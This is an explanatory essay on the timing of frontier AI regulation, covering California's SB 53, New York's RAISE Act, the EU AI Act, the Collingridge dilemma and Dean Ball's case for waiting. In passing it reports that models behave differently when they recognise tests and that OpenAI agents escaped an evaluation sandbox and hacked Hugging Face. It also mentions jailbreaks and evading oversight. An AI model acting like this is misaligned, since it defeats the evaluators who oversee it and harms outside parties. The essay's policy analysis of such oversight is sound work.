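# Regulating frontier AI while it is being built, or debating future scenarios first

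## Why the timing of AI regulation is disputed

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. Governments have argued about how to regulate these developers since at least the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Much of the argument is about what developers should test, what they should disclose, and what they should not build at all.

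People also disagree about when to regulate AI. Some want legislatures to write rules for the systems that exist today. Others would wait until someone has shown a harm, and a third group thinks some dangers would do damage before any legislature could respond. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on factual questions, such as how early a danger becomes visible and how long a law takes to pass.

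### How a frontier model is made, and where a law can take hold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. First, developers collect and clean text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on the data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Next, they build the model into a system by adding a chat window, content filters or software that lets it plan and use tools. They deploy the system inside the company or to customers and the public. They keep changing it after deployment, since further fine-tuning costs much less than a new pre-training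 run.

A law can apply at any of these stages, so choosing a stage also means choosing when to regulate. A legislature that wants to act early can attach duties to training. The common trigger is training compute, the amount of calculation in a training run, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. Rules about data would apply even earlier. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers kept a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering its training data. A law can also require tests before release, although passing a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

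Most frontier AI law so far applies when a developer releases a model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the main texts and found this in both American state laws they examined, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and require the developer to publish a transparency report at that point.

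Before releasing a model, however, a developer often lets only its own staff use it for a time. Kwon and Casper argue that this period deserves more attention than it gets. Companies run internal versions with fewer safeguards, may give them access to code and servers that customers' versions would not have, and use them to help build the next model. Users, researchers and journalists notice problems with released models, but they cannot see internal use, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses or is obliged to disclose.

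The two state laws partly cover companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

The law is less clear in Europe. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering most internal use, because the Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the question open. Even if Kwon and Casper are right, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes for an internal-only model,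 rather than the detailed report that comes with a market release.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. A company might assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily through February, connect it to new tools, and have a considerably more capable model by March, even though no single change looked important. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a new report when capabilities change materially, while California and New York have developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification. Under both approaches, the developer is the first to judge whether its model has changed enough to matter.

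### The kinds of legal instrument, and where binding ones exist

People use "regulation" loosely for several instruments that differ in whom they bind and how quickly they can be changed. A statute is a law passed by a legislature and enforced by courts. It generally stands until the legislature amends or repeals it, so a mistake in a statute can last. An agency rule also binds companies, but a regulator writes it under powers granted by statute. The regulator can revise the rule within those powers without a new vote in the legislature.

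An executive order is an instruction from a president to the executive branch, and it mostly directs agencies rather than companies. A president can issue one in a day, and the next president can cancel it just as fast, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that courts ordinarily will not enforce. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

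These categories overlap. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most did so as a matter of company policy; California and New York have since made it a legal requirement for large frontier developers to publish one. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the code explains how signatories can comply with articles of the AI Act that bind them whether or not they sign.

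As of December 2026, the European Union and a few American states have binding laws aimed at frontier developers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a February briefing, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is in force. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 but takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. Illinois also has a law. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but in early December the Associated Press reported no consensus on what a final law would contain or whether it should preempt state laws. Outside these jurisdictions, most management of frontier risk was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues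 surveyed it for their February report.

### Three accounts of the timing problem

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this timing problem in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, he argued, a society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

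Much of Collingridge's work is about why controlling a technology becomes expensive and what to do about it. Other technologies and habits adapt to a new technology until nobody can change it without changing them as well, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Competition makes this worse, since firms and nations that race to improve one technology stop exploring alternatives to it. Experts with a stake in the technology also make it worse by discounting criticism. Some technologies are inflexible from the start because they have long lead times, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

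Collingridge still thought control was possible. He reasoned that if nobody can forecast the harms, decision-makers should prefer choices where a mistake would be tolerable and quickly discovered, and where the "control cost", his term for what it takes to apply a remedy, is low. In practice this meant taking small steps, keeping several technical options open, and scrutinizing the technology for as long as it is in use. The drawback is that many small units give up the economies of scale that a few large ones would bring.

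Frontier AI only partly fits Collingridge's picture. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and applications in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so fixing a model after deployment can disrupt a great many users. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values produced by training, nobody can recall them. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it far faster than a utility can replace a reactor, so Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct looks practicable for such models. Critics have also objected that the dilemma divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late, when much of the shaping happens in between. Developers continue to modify some models after release, which lends this objection some support.

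Legal scholars describe a different mismatch, which they call the pacing problem. Technology changes ever faster, while law-making stays slow or gets slower because legislatures deadlock, agencies find their own rules hard to revise, and court cases drag on. As a result, some products are covered by rules that no longer fit them, and others by none. Even a legislature that fully understands a danger might still face a long legislative lag, the time from recognising a problem to having an enforceable rule.

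Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years. As an example, they cite some current rules that use training compute to decide which models to cover. Developers have since achieved large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering, and a threshold based only on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

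In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, the Arizona State University law professor Gary Marchant argues that governments should rely on soft law, meaning codes, standards and commitments that set expectations without the force of a statute. He admits that soft law is far from perfect but defends it as the least bad form of governance available. It is quicker than legislation, but its success depends on companies complying even when doing so is against their interests, and supporters of binding rules doubt that they will.

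Slowing the technology could also narrow the gap. Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to all frontier AI development. According to the Associated Press, he thinks a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. But Congress would presumably have to impose the pause, and it would face the same lag in doing so.

The third account is the "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues also worry that the rules will become hard to change.

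They attribute the slowness partly to gaps in the science and partly to secrecy. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Companies also keep much of what they know private, including the results of internal evaluations. Researchers have solid data on some risks, such as software vulnerabilities and AI-generated media, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

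In 2025, several companies had to decide how to act on a risk they had not confirmed. Their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This is far from showing that the models would do so, and it remains hard to tell how much the physical difficulty of making such weapons still holds people back. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A government facing the same decision would normally know less than they did.

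Some rules ease the dilemma because they produce evidence. A duty to publish safety procedures or report incidents gives a government information it would not otherwise have, and little is lost if the duty proves useless. Bengio and colleagues count such measures as progress but caution that they are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be. Evidence also goes out of date. Their review, which covers work published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control. A year later the Associated Press reported that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A legislator who relied on the review would want a newer one, although the attacks do not refute its conclusion, since people can regain control after an unauthorised attack.

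### Four positions

Four positions recur in the debate over when to regulate frontier AI. Some want legislatures to pass limited rules for existing systems, learn from the results, and amend the rules accordingly. Others want lawmakers to wait until someone has demonstrated a harm, because they argue that rules based on guesses tend to miss their target and then remain in force. A third group wants to act before the danger appears, arguing that for some risks the time between the first visible sign and serious harm is shorter than any legislature would need to respond. The fourth position is to pass laws now that specify which duties or powers take effect if a stated condition is met.

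Someone can consistently favor different timing for different AI risks, because the risks differ in how much warning they give and whether the damage could be repaired. They might wait on employment, where Bengio and colleagues report no effect on total jobs so far, but want limited rules now on AI-assisted fraud, which is well documented although data on its scale are thin. They might also want powers ready in advance for biological weapons, where the tests are inconclusive and the first clear proof could be an attack.

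## The case for regulating existing systems and learning from it

People who want legislatures to act now argue that governments can learn things by placing a limited rule on systems already in use that they cannot learn by waiting, and that legislatures can then correct the rule. They rarely claim that the first rules will be good. California's SB 53 is the clearest American attempt to learn by regulating. It has developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, presents this approach as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which was published three months before the governor signed the law.

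The argument is that a duty to disclose or report gives the government information it lacked. By handling that information, the government develops staff who can judge it. Enforcing the rule shows where its drafters went wrong, and the legislature then amends it.

### From a first rule to a better one

Collecting information is the easiest part of the case to defend. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that if nobody knows enough to write safety requirements, as some people say, the government should start gathering the information it needs at once. It could ask developers how much they spend on cybersecurity, how many chips they train on and how they protect whistleblowers. Even someone who thinks today's safety tests are worthless could accept a duty to report this information, because it doesn't restrict how developers build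 their systems.

SB 53 requires a developer that discovers a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers must also address catastrophic risks in their disclosures, meaning risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

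This produces useful information only if a company knows what its models are doing and describes it honestly, in terms that officials can compare with other companies' filings. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Belli (2026) is more critical in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, arguing that the company runs the evaluation, picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result, and no third party has to confirm any of it.

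Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, would still rather have a legal duty than none. Social media companies once voluntarily let outside researchers study their data, but American researchers had no legal right to that access, and the companies later withdrew it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising, in 2023 Twitter ended free academic access, and in 2024 Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle.

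Developers' disclosures are of little use until someone competent reads them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, expects an office that receives these disclosures to become the "seed crystal" of any later regulatory agency, because its staff would see the whole field rather than one company's part of it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that filing the quarterly risk summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed, may become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them.

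The office also has to compete for staff. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie guide, now works there, but another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI. Three job changes prove very little, but they show that AI companies want this expertise too.

Outsiders can't easily make up for a weak staff. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the public will get an anonymised annual summary. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a report may describe a security hole that someone else could use, but secrecy also leaves independent researchers little chance of noticing what the officials missed.

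In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This gave lawmakers a specific gap to examine. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). SB 53 already requires developers to assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*), so the proposal would add explicit monitoring to that duty.

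But the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. If the company had kept quiet, a threshold that was too high would have hidden the evidence that it needed lowering. Another weakness is that only the attorney general can bring cases under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. If the attorney general never sues, no court will clarify the law's vaguer terms.

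Amending a law depends on the legislature finding time and a majority. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology may advise on redefining which developers the law covers. That advice could prompt an amendment, but the legislature is free to ignore it. The legislature does revise other technology laws. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, the bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 include a stricter replacement for the state's children's online design code and a change that makes data brokers check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. Neither concerned frontier AI, where the record of amendment is much shorter.

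Even the people who wrote the state laws doubt that legislatures can keep up. In September 2026 Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI's advance "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They added that a pact would not replace legislation.

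### Whether a government gets only one attempt

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich made the general case for revisable rules in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026. They describe a choice between acting wrongly and not acting, much like the evidence dilemma, and call it a fallacy because it assumes that a government has only one chance to regulate AI, when people can change regulations once they understand more.

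Supporters of regulating existing systems expect early rules to focus on the wrong dangers. When steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Supporters think waiting until the risks are clearer is no better, because inaction also shapes what happens, as it does when pollution is left unchecked.

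Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser then concede that rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them, because political agreement is hard to reach and institutions favour stability over revision. This hurts their case more than they allow, since it requires governments to actually change their rules, not just be able to. Their response is that regulators should gather evidence and adjust throughout a rule's life, and should also evaluate their own learning. They admit this is difficult in practice.

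When rules are easy to revise, lobbyists can also get them weakened quickly, a danger their opening example illustrates. The European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, and commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration. Whatever the merits of the changes, civil society groups that had worked for the Act feared losing protections they had only just won. Easy revision also doesn't help when a harm is irreversible.

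In his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't compare every possible policy against every value, so they do better to consider small changes to existing policy and correct them as results come in. People can often agree on such a change even when they disagree about ultimate aims. This approach, known as incrementalism, works best when next year's problem resembles this year's, which is uncertain for frontier AI.

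Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel developed a related idea, democratic experimentalism, in a 1998 law review article. They wanted local bodies to try different solutions and a central body to make them share their results, so they could learn from each other. American states have tried different solutions, but no federal statute on frontier AI gives an agency the job of comparing the results, and California's confidential reports make it harder for anyone else to do so.

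### Rules chosen for what they reveal

A legislature that wants to learn from regulation can choose measures partly for the evidence they would produce. Among other measures, policy researchers have suggested that governments encourage developers to have outsiders evaluate a model before its release, with both sides disclosing who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad results. They have also suggested requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, since journalists and academics often find harms that officials miss.

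A reporting system for adverse events could collect cases of actual harm after AI systems are released. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already runs a database of cyber incidents. A version for AI would need basic rules, including who must report, what counts as an adverse event and who gets told.

Independent researchers also need legal protection. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to break them, which violates many developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for good-faith research, and American law already has similar provisions in cybersecurity. Of these measures, a safe harbour most directly answers Belli's complaint, because it lets researchers produce evidence that the developer did not select. A government can also strengthen defences that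 would be worth having even without AI, such as controls on suppliers of biological materials.

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks debates about AI law focus too much on what the rules should be and too little on the institutions that make them. In 2023, she, Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry that would collect information about frontier models without requiring them to pass any test or review. A developer that wanted to deploy a model would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks.

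The registry proposal would start just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. This threshold was based on where the government's knowledge ended, with no claim that danger began there. A legislature could therefore create the registry without deciding whether to believe Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who think AI poses existential risks, or Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are ridiculous.

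Suspending a model's registration could quickly stop its deployment, because commercial buyers would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers check that a worker may legally work. But developers would have to register a model only when they sought to deploy it in the country, so the registry could miss much of the internal use that Kwon and Casper worry about.

Hadfield also wants AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, to be registered. If an agent signs a contract with a supplier and then breaks it, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Companies register an address and a representative who accepts legal papers for this purpose, and Hadfield proposes an equivalent for agents. An agent that broke the law could lose its registration, and with it most of its economic value.

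Her most ambitious proposal, made with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a "regulatory market". The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to develop a bioweapon than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators to work out the tests and requirements. Developers would have to sign up with one of them, and a regulator whose methods failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield hopes this would attract the money and expertise that public agencies lack, while elected governments still decided how much risk to accept.

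Private regulators might compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a regulator that loses its licence loses its whole market, though she accepts that the scheme depends on the government's capacity to oversee these firms. That seems manageable for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. With bioweapons, officials can't wait for attacks to happen, so they would have to judge the private regulator's tests directly, but the reason for using private regulators was that governments lacked that skill.

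The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American securities brokers, is a partial precedent for private regulation of AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say FINRA functions only because it is backed by nearly a century of federal securities law and overseen by a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. By that reasoning, a private AI regulator would need a capable public agency overseeing it from the start.

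### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Better forecasts would not settle every dispute about AI, because people who agree on the probability of a disaster may still disagree about how much medical progress would justify the risk, or who should bear it. Hadfield sees a "democratic deficit" in leaving such choices to AI companies and industry-led standards bodies. Elected legislatures can make these choices openly, and voters can remove legislators who make them badly.

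A concrete rule also gives the people it affects something specific to contest. The No Robo Bosses Act, sponsored by a California labour federation, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The business group CalChamber objected that its definitions were too broad, but Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Workers and employers could see what the bill would change for them and object to particular clauses, which is much harder to do with a scenario about mass automation.

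In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft and asked for criticism. Their bill would put binding duties on the largest frontier developers and preempt state laws that specifically regulate model development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those that quickly attacked the preemption clause.

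If legislatures hold back from regulating AI, the executive may improvise its own rules. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this sort of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

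The democratic argument has limits, because people in other countries have no vote in California or Washington, and companies usually have better access to legislators than the public does. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

American politicians who argue for acting soon often bring up social media. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", as Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported. He wanted Congress to act on AI before the risks became real, which goes further than regulating harms people can already observe. Maria Cantwell drew the same comparison in a statement about children, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts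 Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*: "We cannot make the same mistake now that AI is becoming more pervasive."

The comparison is more complicated than these quotations suggest, because Congress did pass an early internet law. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online platforms from being treated as the publishers of what their users post. The advocacy group ARI, whose president Brad Carson testified to the Senate about the law, says courts have applied it far more broadly than Congress intended. Trahan complains that nothing ever required Congress to seriously evaluate whether Section 230 was working. If she is right, passing a law early achieves little unless the legislature also has a reason to revisit it.

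### Whether a weak first law blocks a better one

Some people who favour regulation fear that a weak first law would satisfy the public demand needed to pass a strong one. An Annenberg survey in 2026 found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A legislature that passed a modest disclosure law could tell those voters it had acted and then move on. Companies that had already paid to comply with that law would have a reason to oppose a stricter one. Preemption would make the problem worse by stopping states from passing stricter laws themselves, and Trahan herself says that preemption without a meaningful federal standard amounts to a moratorium.

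Senator Mark Warner raised a related objection to a bipartisan bill backed by Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. He said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of the bill concerned disclosure after an incident, and "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back". Any law that relies mainly on incident reports has this problem, since the first report may come after serious damage. Warner still wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year as a first step, rather than wait for a perfect bill.

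Ramzanali and Lenhart worry about the cumulative effect of first steps. They borrow the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where quick fixes make each later change harder until a team has to stop and rebuild. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries. They accept that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary now, but such rules leave the surrounding markets for data, cloud computing and app stores untouched. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with a much wider remit.

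Both sides can cite California's experience. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said the governor should have signed the original bill. But by 2025, the realistic alternative to SB 53 may well have been no law.

States continued to legislate after SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois, and they argue that further governance of advanced AI should follow. The Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin designating outside organisations to verify AI risks. These additions partly address the reliance on self-assessment that Belli criticised. They don't prove that the weak law helped, since legislators might have gone further without it, but they are hard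 to reconcile with the claim that a weak law prevents further legislation.

This reply works better for states than for Congress, because one state's law does not stop another from passing a stricter one, whereas a federal law with permanent preemption would. The Obernolte–Trahan draft tries to address this with a sunset clause that would end preemption after three years, in December 2029 on the timetable Trahan described. If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so inaction would no longer protect a weak federal standard. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to take up the subject again.

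## The case for waiting until harm is shown

Supporters of waiting agree that first laws tend to persist, and conclude that a legislature should wait until it understands what it is regulating. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, made this argument in detail in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was arguing against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed.

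Ball wanted legislators to wait for clearer evidence that AI models could cause a catastrophe, not for casualties, and he said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if that evidence came soon. He expected the wait to produce a better bill, fitted to the most likely risks. He thought it would probably come from the federal government rather than California, because evidence of danger would push Washington to act. He also didn't want to set a precedent of regulating new technologies on speculation, since he expected many more promising ones in the next decade.

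### Ball's three premises

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by the time there was evidence of harm, events would be out of control. Ball countered that this view requires accepting three separate claims, and he thinks it is unreasonable to accept all three together.

The first is that models will go from doing almost no harm to causing catastrophic harm, with little in between. Ball, who puts catastrophic harm at around $500 million in damage, finds this the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became useful to attackers could quickly expose valuable, badly defended targets. He thinks something similar could happen with biological weapons, but he is less worried about them because they require equipment and physical work.

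Next, the dangerous models would have to be uncontrolled. Ball sees four ways this could happen and doubts all of them:

- The first dangerous model might be open, with weights that anyone can download. Closed developers led the field in 2024, and Ball thought it highly unlikely that anyone with the necessary billions would publish such a model.
- A closed developer might control its model poorly. Ball replied that these companies can monitor their customers and cut them off. A customer who wanted help with an attack would first have to jailbreak the model, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and the company could detect the attempts.
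- Open developers might soon match the closed ones and release equally dangerous models. Ball named Meta and Mistral, which have investors and a public watching them, and he thought Meta took safety testing seriously.
- A malicious group or state might build its own model. Ball thought only a state could easily afford to, and that a hostile state would hardly fear a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

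Finally, governments would have to stay indifferent while all this happened over perhaps 6 to 18 months. Ball pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He also cited the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the government seize a frontier developer's computers and intellectual property.

### What the premises leave out

The case against waiting depends on whether passing a law takes longer than the warning time, so it doesn't need all three claims in the form Ball gives them. If capabilities jump overnight, even an alarmed government may act too late. But a danger that grows gradually over two years will also arrive before a law that takes three years to pass.

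Even governments that take frontier risk seriously can be slow to legislate. California's legislature did so from February 2024, when the text of SB 1047 came out, but Newsom did not sign a law on the subject until September 2025, about 19 months later. That is slightly longer than Ball's window. Clear evidence of danger might have sped things up, and opposition from people like Ball was one reason for the delay.

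Ball's examples of fast government are mostly emergency powers, and he concedes that Washington has handled slower problems, such as the federal debt, badly. Emergency powers are also blunt, which is in tension with his hope that waiting would produce a carefully tailored law. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Ball complained that it had given about 90 minutes' notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

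Only one of the four routes has to open. If, for illustration, each had an independent 10 percent chance of opening, the chance of at least one opening would be about 34 percent. Four separate arguments that each route is unlikely can therefore be less reassuring together than they seem.

Ball's predictions have had a mixed record since 2024. He was right that closed developers would stay ahead, and in 2026 he still saw a "distinct lag" for open models. But he had expected the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026, and it had not. In 2024 he had also suggested that China's government would find a catastrophically capable model as threatening as anyone else would. By 2026 he thought the government seemed more worried about jobs than about catastrophic risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

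The list also omits harm that begins inside the company. "Poorly controlled by its developer" could cover such a case, but Ball's answer to it is about catching customers who misuse a released model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, no customer was involved, so monitoring customers would not have helped. Someone could steal a closed model's weights, which would give a hostile group a model it could not have built.

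### How Ball's view changed

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ball explained why he had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. Late amendments to SB 1047 had persuaded him that there was a plausible case for it, but he still thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its training-compute threshold. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was "well within sight". He came to support SB 53 even though it also used a compute threshold, which he expects to work less well over time.

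Ball changed his mind because of a new capability, before anyone had demonstrated a catastrophic harm. That is consistent with his 2024 essay, but it is a much lower standard than waiting until harm is shown. He also said that little had been lost in the meantime, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events. California was also able to act once the case looked stronger partly because legislators who had not waited already had a bill to revise.

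Ball still believes that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". His main exception is post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts are close to mathematically certain that such computers could break existing encryption, and they know what the remedy looks like, so acting early makes sense. He views defences against biological and cyber attacks similarly.

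Ball thinks governing AI systems as a whole is different, and he gives continual learning as an example. Developers might let a model learn on the job by giving it a huge amount of text to consult, and the rules might then need little change. Or the model might update its own weights as it works, which would create different risks. Ball doesn't want to write a law that assumes either approach.

By February 2026, when Hyperdimensional published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball was more concerned about what companies were doing out of public view. He still opposed safety and security standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones, but he welcomed that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover risks from internal use. Like Belli, he objected to the lack of outside checks, which he compared to making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day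 of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball wanted private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, to start verifying developers' claims within a year or two.

In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy, while keeping the right to publish without the company's approval, as he announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. Around that time he addressed the gap that Kwon and Casper describe, arguing that companies would increasingly make their most consequential AI decisions before any public release. This is close to the route missing from his 2024 list. His employer now has a large stake in how legislators respond to it.

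### Rules that outlive their reasons

Ball's main reason for caution is that early rules shape what comes after them. He says, for example, that he doesn't know whether open models will prevent a few enormous companies from acquiring too much power or turn out to be a terrible idea. A law that made them hard to publish could settle the question by accident. He also fears that professional groups, such as teachers' unions, would use a regulator set up for catastrophic risks to protect jobs from AI.

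The EU's AI Act shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. *A Moving Target* (Anton Leicht, 2025) describes the Act's drafters as repeatedly writing rules for a technical approach that developers then moved beyond. They started with rules for AI systems built for specific uses. When general-purpose models became central, they added provisions based on training compute and duties before deployment. More frequent releases and the gains from longer computation that Bengio and colleagues describe then made those provisions harder to apply.

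The EU AI Act retains traces of its first version. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the drafters wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for systems and did not adapt it when they added model duties that rely on it.

Leicht says he couldn't tell a government today what comprehensive AI regulation should contain, because he doesn't know which technical approach will last. Ownership of computing power doesn't show which one will, since the same chips can serve many approaches. Economic effects would be a more reliable sign, but they might appear too late, because a modest technical gain could push a model past a dangerous threshold before the effects showed up in national statistics.

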